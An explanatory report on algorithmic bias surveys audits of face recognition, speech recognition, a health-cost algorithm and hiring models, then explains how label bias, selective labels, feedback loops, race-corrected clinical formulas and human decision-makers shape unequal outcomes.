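Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made face analysis a standard example of algorithmic bias. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that classify faces as male or female. Existing test collections contained few darker-skinned women, so they assembled a new collection from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Overall, the programs classified about 88% to 94% of faces correctly. They misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

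Buolamwini and Gebru could not tell where these gaps came from, because they saw only the programs' answers. In a 2019 follow-up, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions from the three companies and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points on the same photographs. Most of the original gap was therefore avoidable. But a company can change its training photographs and its network at once, and the test results would not show which change had helped.

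### Recognising faces

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, object that people often cite studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which works differently. A classifier puts one face into a category. A recognition program converts each of two photographs into a list of numbers, calculates a similarity score for the two lists, and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

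Most systems use one threshold for everyone, which can produce different false match rates if one group's faces tend to get higher similarity scores. Suppose the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 0.5 in group B. At a threshold of 2, the program falsely matches 2.3% of pairs in group A and 6.7% in group B. At a threshold of 4, it falsely matches 0.003% and 0.023%. Raising the threshold therefore reduces bias measured as the difference between the rates, from 4.4 percentage points to 0.02, but increases bias measured as their ratio, from about three to about seven.

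Grother and colleagues criticise academic studies that compare false negatives at a fixed false positive rate instead of a fixed threshold. Fixing the rate separately for each group hides the false positive gap that people would experience in practice.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US police, immigration, visa and border records. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people from eastern Europe. False positives were also two to five times as common among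 women as among men.

NIST has continued these tests. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports that, at a single threshold, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

When a system searches a database, the gap in false matches between groups also depends on how many people of each group the database contains. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for two women, 1 in 10 million for two men and zero for a woman and a man. Multiplying each same-sex rate by the number of people of that sex gives an average of 0.2 false matches per search for a woman and 0.008 per search for a man. The gap is 100-fold per comparison but only 25-fold per search, because the database contains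 a quarter as many women as men.

The database can widen a gap too. In NIST's tests, one algorithm had about 200 times as many searches with false matches for East Asian women as for eastern European women. But the database included 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 eastern European women. By the same arithmetic, the gap per comparison would be about 60-fold. (This is a rough estimate, since people had different numbers of photographs and some algorithms do not treat each comparison separately.)

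### What differences between vendors suggest

Grother and colleagues did not try to explain the gaps they measured. Still, they gave every algorithm the same photographs, so a gap that varies from one algorithm to another can't come from the photographs alone.

Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Developers probably train on photographs of people near them, so this suggests that the mix of faces in the training data affects these rates. The evidence is indirect, because Grother and colleagues knew where the developers were but not which photographs they had used.

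Other vendors, including the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, submitted search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives. One of NEC's was also among the most accurate in the test, so an algorithm can be accurate without a large gap. The gap may be absent partly because some algorithms adjust each score according to the other scores from the same search. If a woman's photograph scores fairly high against thousands of strangers, a high score against one more stranger is weaker evidence of a match, and an algorithm that accounts for this can avoid some false matches.

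NIST now attributes gaps in false positive rates to developers not training their algorithms on diverse data, which is a fault in the data, and not training them to equalise those rates, which is a choice about the algorithm. The vendor comparisons fit both explanations but can't show how much each contributes, because the vendors differ in both their data and their algorithms. Measuring the algorithm's contribution would require training both vendors' networks on the same photographs.

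False negatives are more clearly linked to how a photograph is taken. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cites poor lighting for dark-skinned people and cameras not adjusted for someone very tall or short. In Grother and colleagues' tests, Black people had the lowest false negative rates in police mugshots, which are taken under standard conditions. In hurried border photographs, false negatives were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Image quality may plausibly explain the reversal, but the two sets also contained different people, and the mugshot result may reflect the time between photographs.

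### The UK police search system

Police across the UK use a program from the company Cognitec to compare pictures of unknown suspects with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the program independently, and the government published the results in December 2025 as *Facial Recognition Technologies*. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The Laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. It included the volunteer's own photograph in the database for some searches and left it out for others, so it always knew the right answer, whereas ProPublica could not be as certain who had reoffended when it audited COMPAS.

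Without a threshold, the program was almost perfect. It ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns candidates when the right person is not in the database, and all of them are wrong. These are the results for Black and white volunteers at five thresholds:

| Threshold | False positives, Black | False positives, white | Gap (points) | Missed, Black | Missed, white |
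|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 51.0% | 11.6% | 39.4 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 23.7% | 2.4% | 21.3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.80 | 5.5% | 0.04% | 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.6 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 13.1% | 8.7% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the false positive gap from 39.4 points to 5.5. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rises from about 4 to more than 100, though the ratio at 0.80 is very imprecise because the white rate is so close to zero. At 0.90 neither group has any false positives, but a gap appears in how often searches miss the right person. The false positive rate also differs greatly by sex among Black people. At 0.80, it is 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

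A threshold that works in the test may be too low for the real database, which holds more than 19 million photographs. At a threshold of 0.85, 0.2% of all test searches produced a false positive. If every photograph is equally likely to cause one, the real database, which is about 105 times as large as the test database, would produce false positives in roughly one search in five. The true figure depends on who is in the database and on how the program calculates its scores.

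The makeup of the test database can't explain the gap, because it held equal numbers from each group and so gave nobody more chances of a false match than anyone else. The gap could still have come from unrepresentative training photographs or a poor choice of algorithm. The test can't distinguish between the two, since the Laboratory ran the finished program without access to information about how Cognitec had built it.

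The Laboratory also examined the effect of whom police search for. A false match harms someone whose photograph is in the database, and that person usually belongs to the same group as the suspect. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. If searches instead followed the pattern of arrests, the shares would be 9% and 29%. The Laboratory concludes that the choice of people to search for can matter more than algorithmic bias. That is true of this change, but the program's errors would still be far from proportionate to arrests, since Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests in this calculation and white men for 69%.

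Human checks might catch many of the false matches. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, a trained user and an investigating officer must check every potential match. According to the same answer, ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of it more than a year later, and its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing in *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use the system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Raising the threshold has the same drawback for the police, because it removes correct candidates along with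 false ones.

The government has also commissioned a test of an Idemia algorithm for a new national service, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Idemia's success in the 2019 NIST test is encouraging, but the police will need results for the version and threshold they use.

### Speech recognition

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, went further towards locating a gap without access to the systems' code. They tested speech-to-text programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 snippets from each group by the speaker's age and sex and the length of the recording, for a total of 19.8 hours. Human experts had already transcribed the interviews, which gave the researchers a standard for counting mistakes:

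word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. A program that replaces two words and leaves out one in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 0.3.

The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and the relative gap was similar for all five programs. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with rates of 0.27 and 0.15. Black men had the highest average rate, at 0.41. If a transcript with at least half as many errors as words is considered useless, the programs failed on 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers'.

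Speech recognition systems of that period generally had two main parts. An *acoustic model* linked sounds to possible words, and a *language model* judged which words were likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap:

- *Vocabulary*. The programs might not have known some of the words Black speakers used. But 98% to 99% of the words that either group spoke appeared somewhere in the programs' own transcripts.
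- *Grammar*. The language models might have found Black speakers' sentences harder to predict. The companies' models were secret, so the researchers used three public ones, including GPT-2. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of words a model considers plausible at each point. GPT-2's average was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, so Black speakers' sentences were easier to predict.
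- *Sound*. The researchers found 206 pairs of short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had said in identical words. The error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers.

The last test is the most persuasive and points to the acoustic models, because identical words leave little room for differences in vocabulary or grammar. Koenecke and colleagues describe the racial gap as equally large in these phrases, but this is true only of the ratio. The difference, averaged across the five programs, was about 10 percentage points for the identical phrases and 16 points for the full set. The programs transcribed short phrases more accurately for both groups, so the smaller difference doesn't prove that the other 6 points came from vocabulary or grammar.

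The grammar test has a weakness too. GPT-2 handled some features of African American Vernacular English badly, giving "he a pastor" a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". Black speakers' lower average perplexity may be partly due to their smaller vocabulary in these interviews, which makes the next word easier to guess. The companies' language models may also have behaved differently from the public ones.

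Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause is too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data. They couldn't check this, and their recordings don't rule out other explanations. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States. In Princeville, North Carolina, where the median error rate was highest, the interviewers had used cassette tape. Poor sound could raise the error rate even for identical phrases. But the programs also did badly on digital recordings from Washington, DC, and they made more errors when speakers used more features of the dialect. In Rochester, New York, where speakers used the fewest of these features, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the Californian rates of 0.15 and 0.18.

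The audit therefore gives good evidence about which part of the systems failed, but not about whether that part's data or design was at fault. It also covers products from 2019. Many newer speech recognisers use a single network for both jobs, which makes it harder to trace failures to one job or the other.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, an audit of the health-cost algorithm that Paulus and Kent discuss. KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026) credits Obermeyer, a physician and researcher, with revealing that this widely used algorithm underestimated Black patients' health needs. Unlike the auditors of face and speech recognition, Obermeyer's team knew what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, and had its inputs, its scores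 and the patients' later medical records.

The algorithm helped a large hospital choose patients for a programme that gave extra care to people with complex needs. It automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment. It did not use race as an input. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues first compared the scores with patients' later costs. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, so checking the algorithm against its own label would have revealed little wrong. They then compared the scores with patients' health. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure readings and other test results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

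The two results are compatible because equally sick patients cost different amounts. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients, partly because they had poorer access to care and received less of it. The algorithm predicted this lower spending correctly, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

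They then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients and the inputs stayed the same, so the difference came from the choice of label. This comparison resembles the controlled experiments in the previous section, and it gives the audit stronger evidence about the cause than any other audit in this section.

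The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, the Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The mistake was to use cost as a stand-in for need, which Suresh and Guttag would call measurement bias. The cost records could be accurate, and the training procedure did what its developers asked. Changing the label does not remove the reasons Black patients received less care, which lie outside the algorithm. The new label also has a similar problem. Doctors can record only the conditions they diagnose, so if Black patients see doctors less often, a count of diagnoses will understate their illness too.

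### Hiring

The hiring company pymetrics had applicants play online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking, and its models then recommended some applicants to employers. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

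Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule that US regulators use to screen for discrimination. The company's researchers had earlier pooled the data the same way and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

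Pooling results across jobs can hide gaps within individual jobs. Suppose a model for warehouse work recommends 70% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, and a model for finance recommends 30% and 40%. If each group's applications are split evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rate is 50% for both groups. But in finance, the rate for Black applicants is only three-quarters of the rate for white applicants.

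Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately if at least 30 of its applicants had reported belonging to the racial group concerned. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if it broke the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Of the positions tested, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the most favoured group's rate, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

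Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, mistakenly gives the rounded figures of 26% and 15% as shares of applicants instead of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was higher, at 30.7%. The summary also says that these tools increase racial bias, but the data can't establish this because they don't show whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

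A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. They recommend that regulators require separate figures for each position.

These gaps are in selection rates rather than accuracy, so they are not algorithmic bias under the performance definition. Suppose 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants would do a job well, because the groups have had unequal chances to learn it. A model that recommended exactly those people would break the four-fifths rule without making any errors. Another model might recommend half of each group, choosing only white applicants who would do the job well but picking Black applicants at random. It would pass the rule but be much less accurate for Black applicants. To tell the two models apart, an auditor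 needs to know how well the applicants would have done the job.

Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of this and didn't know how accurate the models were. The models may not have been built to predict job performance. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. If an employer's past hiring was biased, resembling its current staff is a poor sign of ability. The games might also measure some groups badly, or applicants might differ from the people on whom pymetrics had checked its model for bias. The company tried to remove bias from each model before use, but the records don't show why some models still had unequal results.

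The audit had one advantage over studies of human recruiters, because a model gives the same answer each time it receives the same data. The researchers could therefore ask pymetrics to run the data of 939 past applicants through 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never sought. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. Such reruns can show how a person's results depend on the model, but not which recommendations were right.

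### What outside auditors lack

To trace a performance gap to its source, an auditor needs the training data, the true outcomes and some way to change the model, and none of these audits had all three.

| Audit | Vendor's training data | True outcomes | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | No | Yes | Could submit photographs |
| NIST face recognition | No | Yes | Could run the algorithms |
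| UK police search | No | Yes | Could run the program |
| Speech recognition | No | Yes, from human transcripts | Could submit recordings |
| Health costs | No | Partly, from medical records | Had the scores and could train substitutes |
| Hiring | No | No | Had the scores, and the vendor ran more tests |

Without the training data, an auditor can't separate data bias from bias added by the algorithm. Two face recognition companies could have programs that make identical errors for different reasons. One might have trained a good network on very few photographs of Black women, while the other had plenty of photographs but stopped training too early. Every test in this section would give the two programs the same result, although the first company needs more data and the second needs to train for longer.

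An auditor can't calculate error rates when outcomes are missing. In hiring, even an employer's full cooperation would only partly solve this problem. The employer can record job performance only for the people it hires, so its records leave out most of the applicants whom the model wrongly rejected. It could learn more by hiring a few applicants at random, regardless of their scores, but that would be expensive for many jobs.

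Access to the model helps most when the auditor can take it apart or rebuild it. Koenecke and colleagues did this in part by finding phrases that isolated one component. Obermeyer and colleagues could do more because they knew which label the algorithm was trained to predict and could train models with a different one. In 2019, NIST tested face recognition algorithms only as the developers had submitted them. If it could retrain them all on the same photographs, it could see which gaps remained.

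Auditors often depend on the companies they audit for access. Bommasani and colleagues had an agreement, unusual in this field, that prevented pymetrics from editing or vetoing their research. They worry that their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data voluntarily, or even from recording applicants' race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

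## Human judgement before and after the prediction

People decide whom to arrest, release, hire or test, and those decisions determine what a model can learn. People also decide what to do with the model's predictions. An auditor who tests only the finished program sees neither step. Counterintuitively, prejudice in the data can under some conditions make a model favour the people who suffered from that prejudice, and hiding race or sex from a model can make the final decisions less equal.

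### Arrests as a record of crime

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but arrests are an imperfect measure of offending, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) cite research from Seattle, where police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested a higher share of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did.

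With a label like this, accurate information can make a model worse. Suppose that in each of two hypothetical neighbourhoods, half the residents commit ten offences a year and the other half commit one. Police catch 10% of offences in the first neighbourhood and 50% in the second.

| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders arrested within a year | 65% | almost 100% |
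| Occasional offenders arrested within a year | 10% | 50% |
| Frequent offenders among those arrested | 87% | 67% |
| Arrested people rearrested the next year | 58% | 83% |

A model that uses neighbourhood as an input correctly predicts that the second neighbourhood will have more rearrests. A judge who took those predictions as a measure of danger would wrongly conclude that people with an arrest in the second neighbourhood are more dangerous, when those in the first are more likely to be frequent offenders. A model without that input would give everyone with an arrest a 75% risk, which predicts arrests less well but does not rank the neighbourhoods wrongly.

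Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this for models in which the extra feature enters linearly. Leaving the feature out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people whose other features are the same, it is positively correlated with the recorded outcome and negatively correlated with the true one, or the reverse. In their simulated data, when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour, the model without neighbourhood predicted crime better than the model with it.

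The rule is hard to apply because nobody has a full record of offences. A developer can check from the records how neighbourhood relates to arrests, but not how it relates to offending. When the researchers used 25,918 real felony cases from a large US county, they had to simulate who reoffended, and the best choice of features depended on what they assumed about offending.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

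Other outcomes are missing. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases him, and a company learns how well an applicant works only if it hires her. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, a form of selection bias in which an earlier human decision determines who has a label.

Many people assume that a model trained on prejudiced decisions must inherit the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that selective labels can produce the opposite. In their model, a police officer searches a pedestrian if

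P(contraband | X, U, R) ≥ c − τR

X is what the officer will record, such as the person's age and the location. U is what the officer sees but does not record, such as the person's behavior. R is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. The threshold c is the same for everyone, except that a prejudiced officer lowers it by τ for Black pedestrians.

Suppose a group of pedestrians have identical records. Half look calm and have a 5% chance of carrying contraband, and half look nervous and have a 25% chance, so the true average is 15% for both races. Officers with a threshold of 20% search only the nervous. If they lower the threshold to 5% for Black pedestrians, they search all of them. These are the values that three different models would learn for Black pedestrians:

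| What the model predicts | Police unprejudiced | Police prejudiced |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using searched people only | 25% | 15% |
| Being searched | 50% | 100% |
| Being searched and carrying contraband | 12.5% | 15% |

White pedestrians always get the value in the first column. With prejudiced police, the first kind of model therefore predicts a risk of 25% for white pedestrians and 15% for Black pedestrians, although their true risks are equal. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. Lowering the search threshold brings less risky people into the data, so the average risk among those searched cannot rise.

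In this example, the model estimates risk correctly for Black pedestrians but overestimates it by 10 points for white pedestrians, so its performance gap disadvantages white people. The prejudice still harmed the Black pedestrians whom officers searched without good reason. The theorem also doesn't imply that a model will always score the disadvantaged group lower. It describes the effect of more prejudice compared with less, and other differences between the groups can outweigh that effect.

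The same thing happens when prejudice keeps people out of the data. Suppose half the applicants of each sex have a 40% chance of doing a job well and half have an 80% chance, and managers can tell which are which from the interview. If they hire all the men but only the stronger women, a model trained on employees' performance will predict a 60% chance of success for men and 80% for women.

Three conditions together produce the reversal:

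- The outcome is known only for people whom the decision-maker selected.
- The decision-maker holds one group to a different threshold, whether from dislike, cost or a mistaken belief.
- The decision-maker acts on informative facts that are missing from the records.

The outcome must also be recorded honestly. If officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians, the first model would learn from that too. The model must also have race, or features that reveal it, among its inputs. If it has neither, more prejudice can move the gap between the groups' scores in either direction.

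The values in the other two rows of the table rise with prejudice, as people usually fear. The second row is the hiring model from earlier in the report, which learned to predict managers' decisions. The third row counts everyone the police did not search as innocent, much as a hospital does when it records untested patients as free of the disease.

Rambachan and Roth tested all three results on New York's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013, which cover over 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They used only the searches of Black and white pedestrians and treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the hidden information. To simulate different degrees of prejudice, they deleted half of these searches each time, so that Black pedestrians made up between 80% and 95% of those left. As prejudice grew, fewer Black pedestrians fell in the riskier half under the first kind of model,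 and more did under the other two. The simulation shows that the effect can be sizeable with realistic features, but the researchers built in the three conditions, so it isn't evidence of how often real officers meet them.

### Inconsistent recruiters and a hiring algorithm

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, found another way for a model to improve on the people who produced its data. In his theory, a recruiter must choose one of two candidates to interview. The stronger would pass with probability p₁ and the weaker with probability p₀, but the recruiter is prejudiced in favour of the weaker. Chance influences such as mood or the weather sometimes lead the recruiter to pick the stronger candidate instead, with a probability q of at most one half.

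The records contain a 1 for everyone who passed and a 0 for everyone else, including people who never got an interview. A model trained on them will favour the stronger candidate only if

qp₁ > (1 − q)p₀

Suppose p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 20%:

| How often the recruiter picks the stronger candidate | Model's estimate, stronger | Model's estimate, weaker | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 20% | Always the weaker |
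| 20% of the time | 12% | 16% | Always the weaker |
| 30% of the time | 18% | 14% | Always the stronger |

In the first row, the model copies the recruiter exactly. In the second, it makes matters worse by removing the accidents that used to help the stronger candidate. In the third, there were enough accidents for the model to learn from. The turning point here is 25% inconsistency. It would be 40% if the stronger candidate had a 30% chance of passing, so correcting a small mistake takes more inconsistency than correcting a large one.

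Cowgill's result and Rambachan and Roth's both hold, even though Cowgill's model uses the third kind of label, which inherits prejudice. The model's estimates are still biased. Even in the last row, it rates the stronger candidate only about 1.3 times as highly as the weaker, when the true ratio is three. But it always picks the candidate with the higher estimate, so the estimates only need to be in the right order. The two theories differ about the recruiter's or officer's private impressions, which must be informative for Rambachan and Roth's result and pure noise for Cowgill's.

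Cowgill tested his theory at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved about 800 with at least a 10% predicted chance of an offer. A random draw guaranteed about half of the 800 an interview, and recruiters decided whether to interview the rest. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

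Recruiters interviewed about half of the approved applicants without a guarantee, and the guarantee raised that share by 30 percentage points. The extra interviews went to applicants the algorithm approved but the recruiters would have turned down. Dividing the extra offers by the extra interviews gives a success rate of 37%. These applicants were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the recruiters approved. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer (about 15% in the paper's main text) and 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive on rough measures such as lines of code.

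The algorithm also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and people without referrals, elite degrees or previous experience. As the theory predicts, the largest gains came from applicants whom recruiters usually rejected but judged inconsistently.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the algorithm found strong applicants whom the recruiters missed. But the experiment covers one job at one company, and success in the interview depended on the interviewers' opinions. In an extension of his theory, Cowgill shows that if the people who grade performance discount one group heavily enough, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters will correct the bias. The experiment also didn't measure whether the algorithm was equally accurate for each group.

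Reading a model's formula can mislead people about whom it helps. An algorithm can give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced applicants, if recruiters used to penalise inexperience more. In Cowgill's data, the weights and the real effects often had opposite signs.

### Predictions that shape the next round of data

When people act on a model's predictions, they also change the records used to train its next version. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and the police send 60 patrols to the first and 40 to the second. If each patrol records one offence, the police will record 60 offences in the first district and 40 in the second. A model that assigns next month's patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60 and 40 again, and can repeat that split for years without any evidence of a mistake. If the police instead send 80 patrols to the district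 with the higher count and 20 to the other, the recorded difference will grow to 80 offences against 20.

Data from another source can weaken this *feedback loop*. Suppose residents of each district also report 50 offences a month, wherever the patrols go. The totals are then 110 and 90, so the next 100 patrols are split 55 and 45. The following month's split is about 53 and 47, and the allocation continues to move towards an equal split.

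Selective labels, where outcomes are recorded only for some decisions, allow some errors to be corrected while others persist. If a bank's model overestimates how likely a group is to repay, the bank makes loans that default, and the next version of the model can be trained on those defaults. If the model underestimates it, the bank rejects applicants who would have repaid and never finds out that they would have.

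Inconsistent human decisions accidentally provide some of the missing evidence, but Cowgill points out that a consistent algorithm removes this source. A company can replace it with deliberate experiments, such as hiring a few applicants at random, and will learn more from well-chosen experiments than from a recruiter's changes of mood.

### Race adjustment in clinical formulas

Designers can put a belief about a group directly into a formula. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when they work badly. Black Americans had higher average creatinine levels, and researchers assumed this was because they had more muscle. As Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the formula for kidney function therefore raised Black patients' estimates by about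 16%. If a hospital referred patients for a transplant when their estimate fell to 20, a Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get 20.9 and have to wait until she was sicker. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

Adjustments to lung tests have a longer history. In the 19th century Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, reported that Black people's lung function was about 20% lower and used this to argue that they were fit for slavery. A 1974 comparison of asbestos workers found a 13% difference, and makers of lung-testing machines later built a modified version of this figure into their software. According to Horsfall and colleagues, these comparisons did not account for social and environmental conditions such as poor nutrition and housing.

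The measurements may have been accurate, but it was an error to treat a lower reading as normal for healthy Black people. Suppose the machine predicts that a white man of a certain age and height will breathe out 5 litres, and that a Black man of the same age and height will breathe out 13% less, or 4.35 litres. A Black man who breathes out 4 litres reaches 92% of his predicted value and seems well. He would reach 80% of the white standard, and 86% of a standard midway between the two.

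Doctors have been moving away from such adjustments since about 2020. A kidney equation published in 2021 omits race, and in 2023 the main European and American lung societies endorsed lung equations that use a single standard. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that by November 2026 a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had given up race-based tools. The change is incomplete even for kidneys. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly, and in June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to race-free estimates for medication decisions.

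Horsfall and colleagues collect estimates of what the new lung equations do:

| Decision | Estimated effect of removing race |
|---|---|
| Lung transplants | Waits shorten by 4.3 days for Black and Asian candidates and lengthen by 1.1 days for Hispanic and white candidates |
| Compensation for lung damage | Eligibility doubles among Black adults and falls by 25% among white adults |
| Jobs that require a lung test, such as firefighting | More Black adults and fewer white adults fail |
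| Lung cancer surgery | Surgeons refer 53% of Black patients instead of 79% |

A lower reading helps a Black patient who needs compensation or a transplant, but it can hurt one who wants to be a firefighter or needs an operation. Whether fewer operations would harm patients depends on how well the new reading predicts who will survive surgery, which these figures don't measure. The figures come from simulations and, for surgery, from surgeons' answers about hypothetical patients. In 2024, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend on the clinical context, and asked researchers to observe the consequences directly instead of simulating them.

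Removing race can also leave an existing bias in place. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a college that predicts applicants' grades partly from teachers' letters. Suppose teachers mark Black pupils down, so that a Black pupil whose letter rates 6 out of 10 does as well at college as a white pupil whose letter rates 8. Only a model that has race among its inputs can adjust for this. The argument holds only if college grades are a fair label. If the label is distorted, as arrests are by uneven policing, adding race can make the model reproduce the distortion more exactly, much as adding the neighbourhood did.

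### When a person makes the final decision

Hiding group membership from a model has a different effect when a person makes the final decision. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) consider a decision-maker who starts with a belief about two groups and revises it after seeing a prediction. The prediction is an average from past records, either for both groups together or for the relevant group alone. They measure the gap between the decision-maker's final estimates for two people who differ only in their group.

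Suppose an employer believes that men score 10 points higher than women on some skill, when the true difference is 2. If the model hides sex, it gives her the same figure for a man and a woman. She may revise her opinion of applicants in general, but she has learned nothing about the difference between the sexes, so she still assumes 10 points. If the model gives separate figures, she moves towards the truth. In the simplest version of the theory, the average gap in her estimates becomes

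(σ²δ + mτ²Δ) / (σ² + mτ²)

δ is the difference she believed in, Δ is the true difference, m is the number of records for each sex, σ² is how much individuals vary, and τ² is how unsure she was at the start. With δ = 10, Δ = 2, σ² = 100, τ² = 25 and m = 12, the gap is 4 points.

| | Model decides | Employer decides with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Model hides sex | 0 points | 10 points |
| Model uses sex | 2 points | 4 points |

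Hiding sex gives the smallest gap if the company acts on the model's figures automatically, but the largest if the employer decides. More records would move the employer's final gap closer to 2 points.

The result depends on her overestimating the difference and being willing to learn. Separate figures would have widened the gap if she had believed that the sexes were equal, and they would have had no effect if she had been so certain that no evidence could change her mind. The theory does not cover someone who dislikes hiring women whatever their ability, because its decision-maker is only trying to be accurate.

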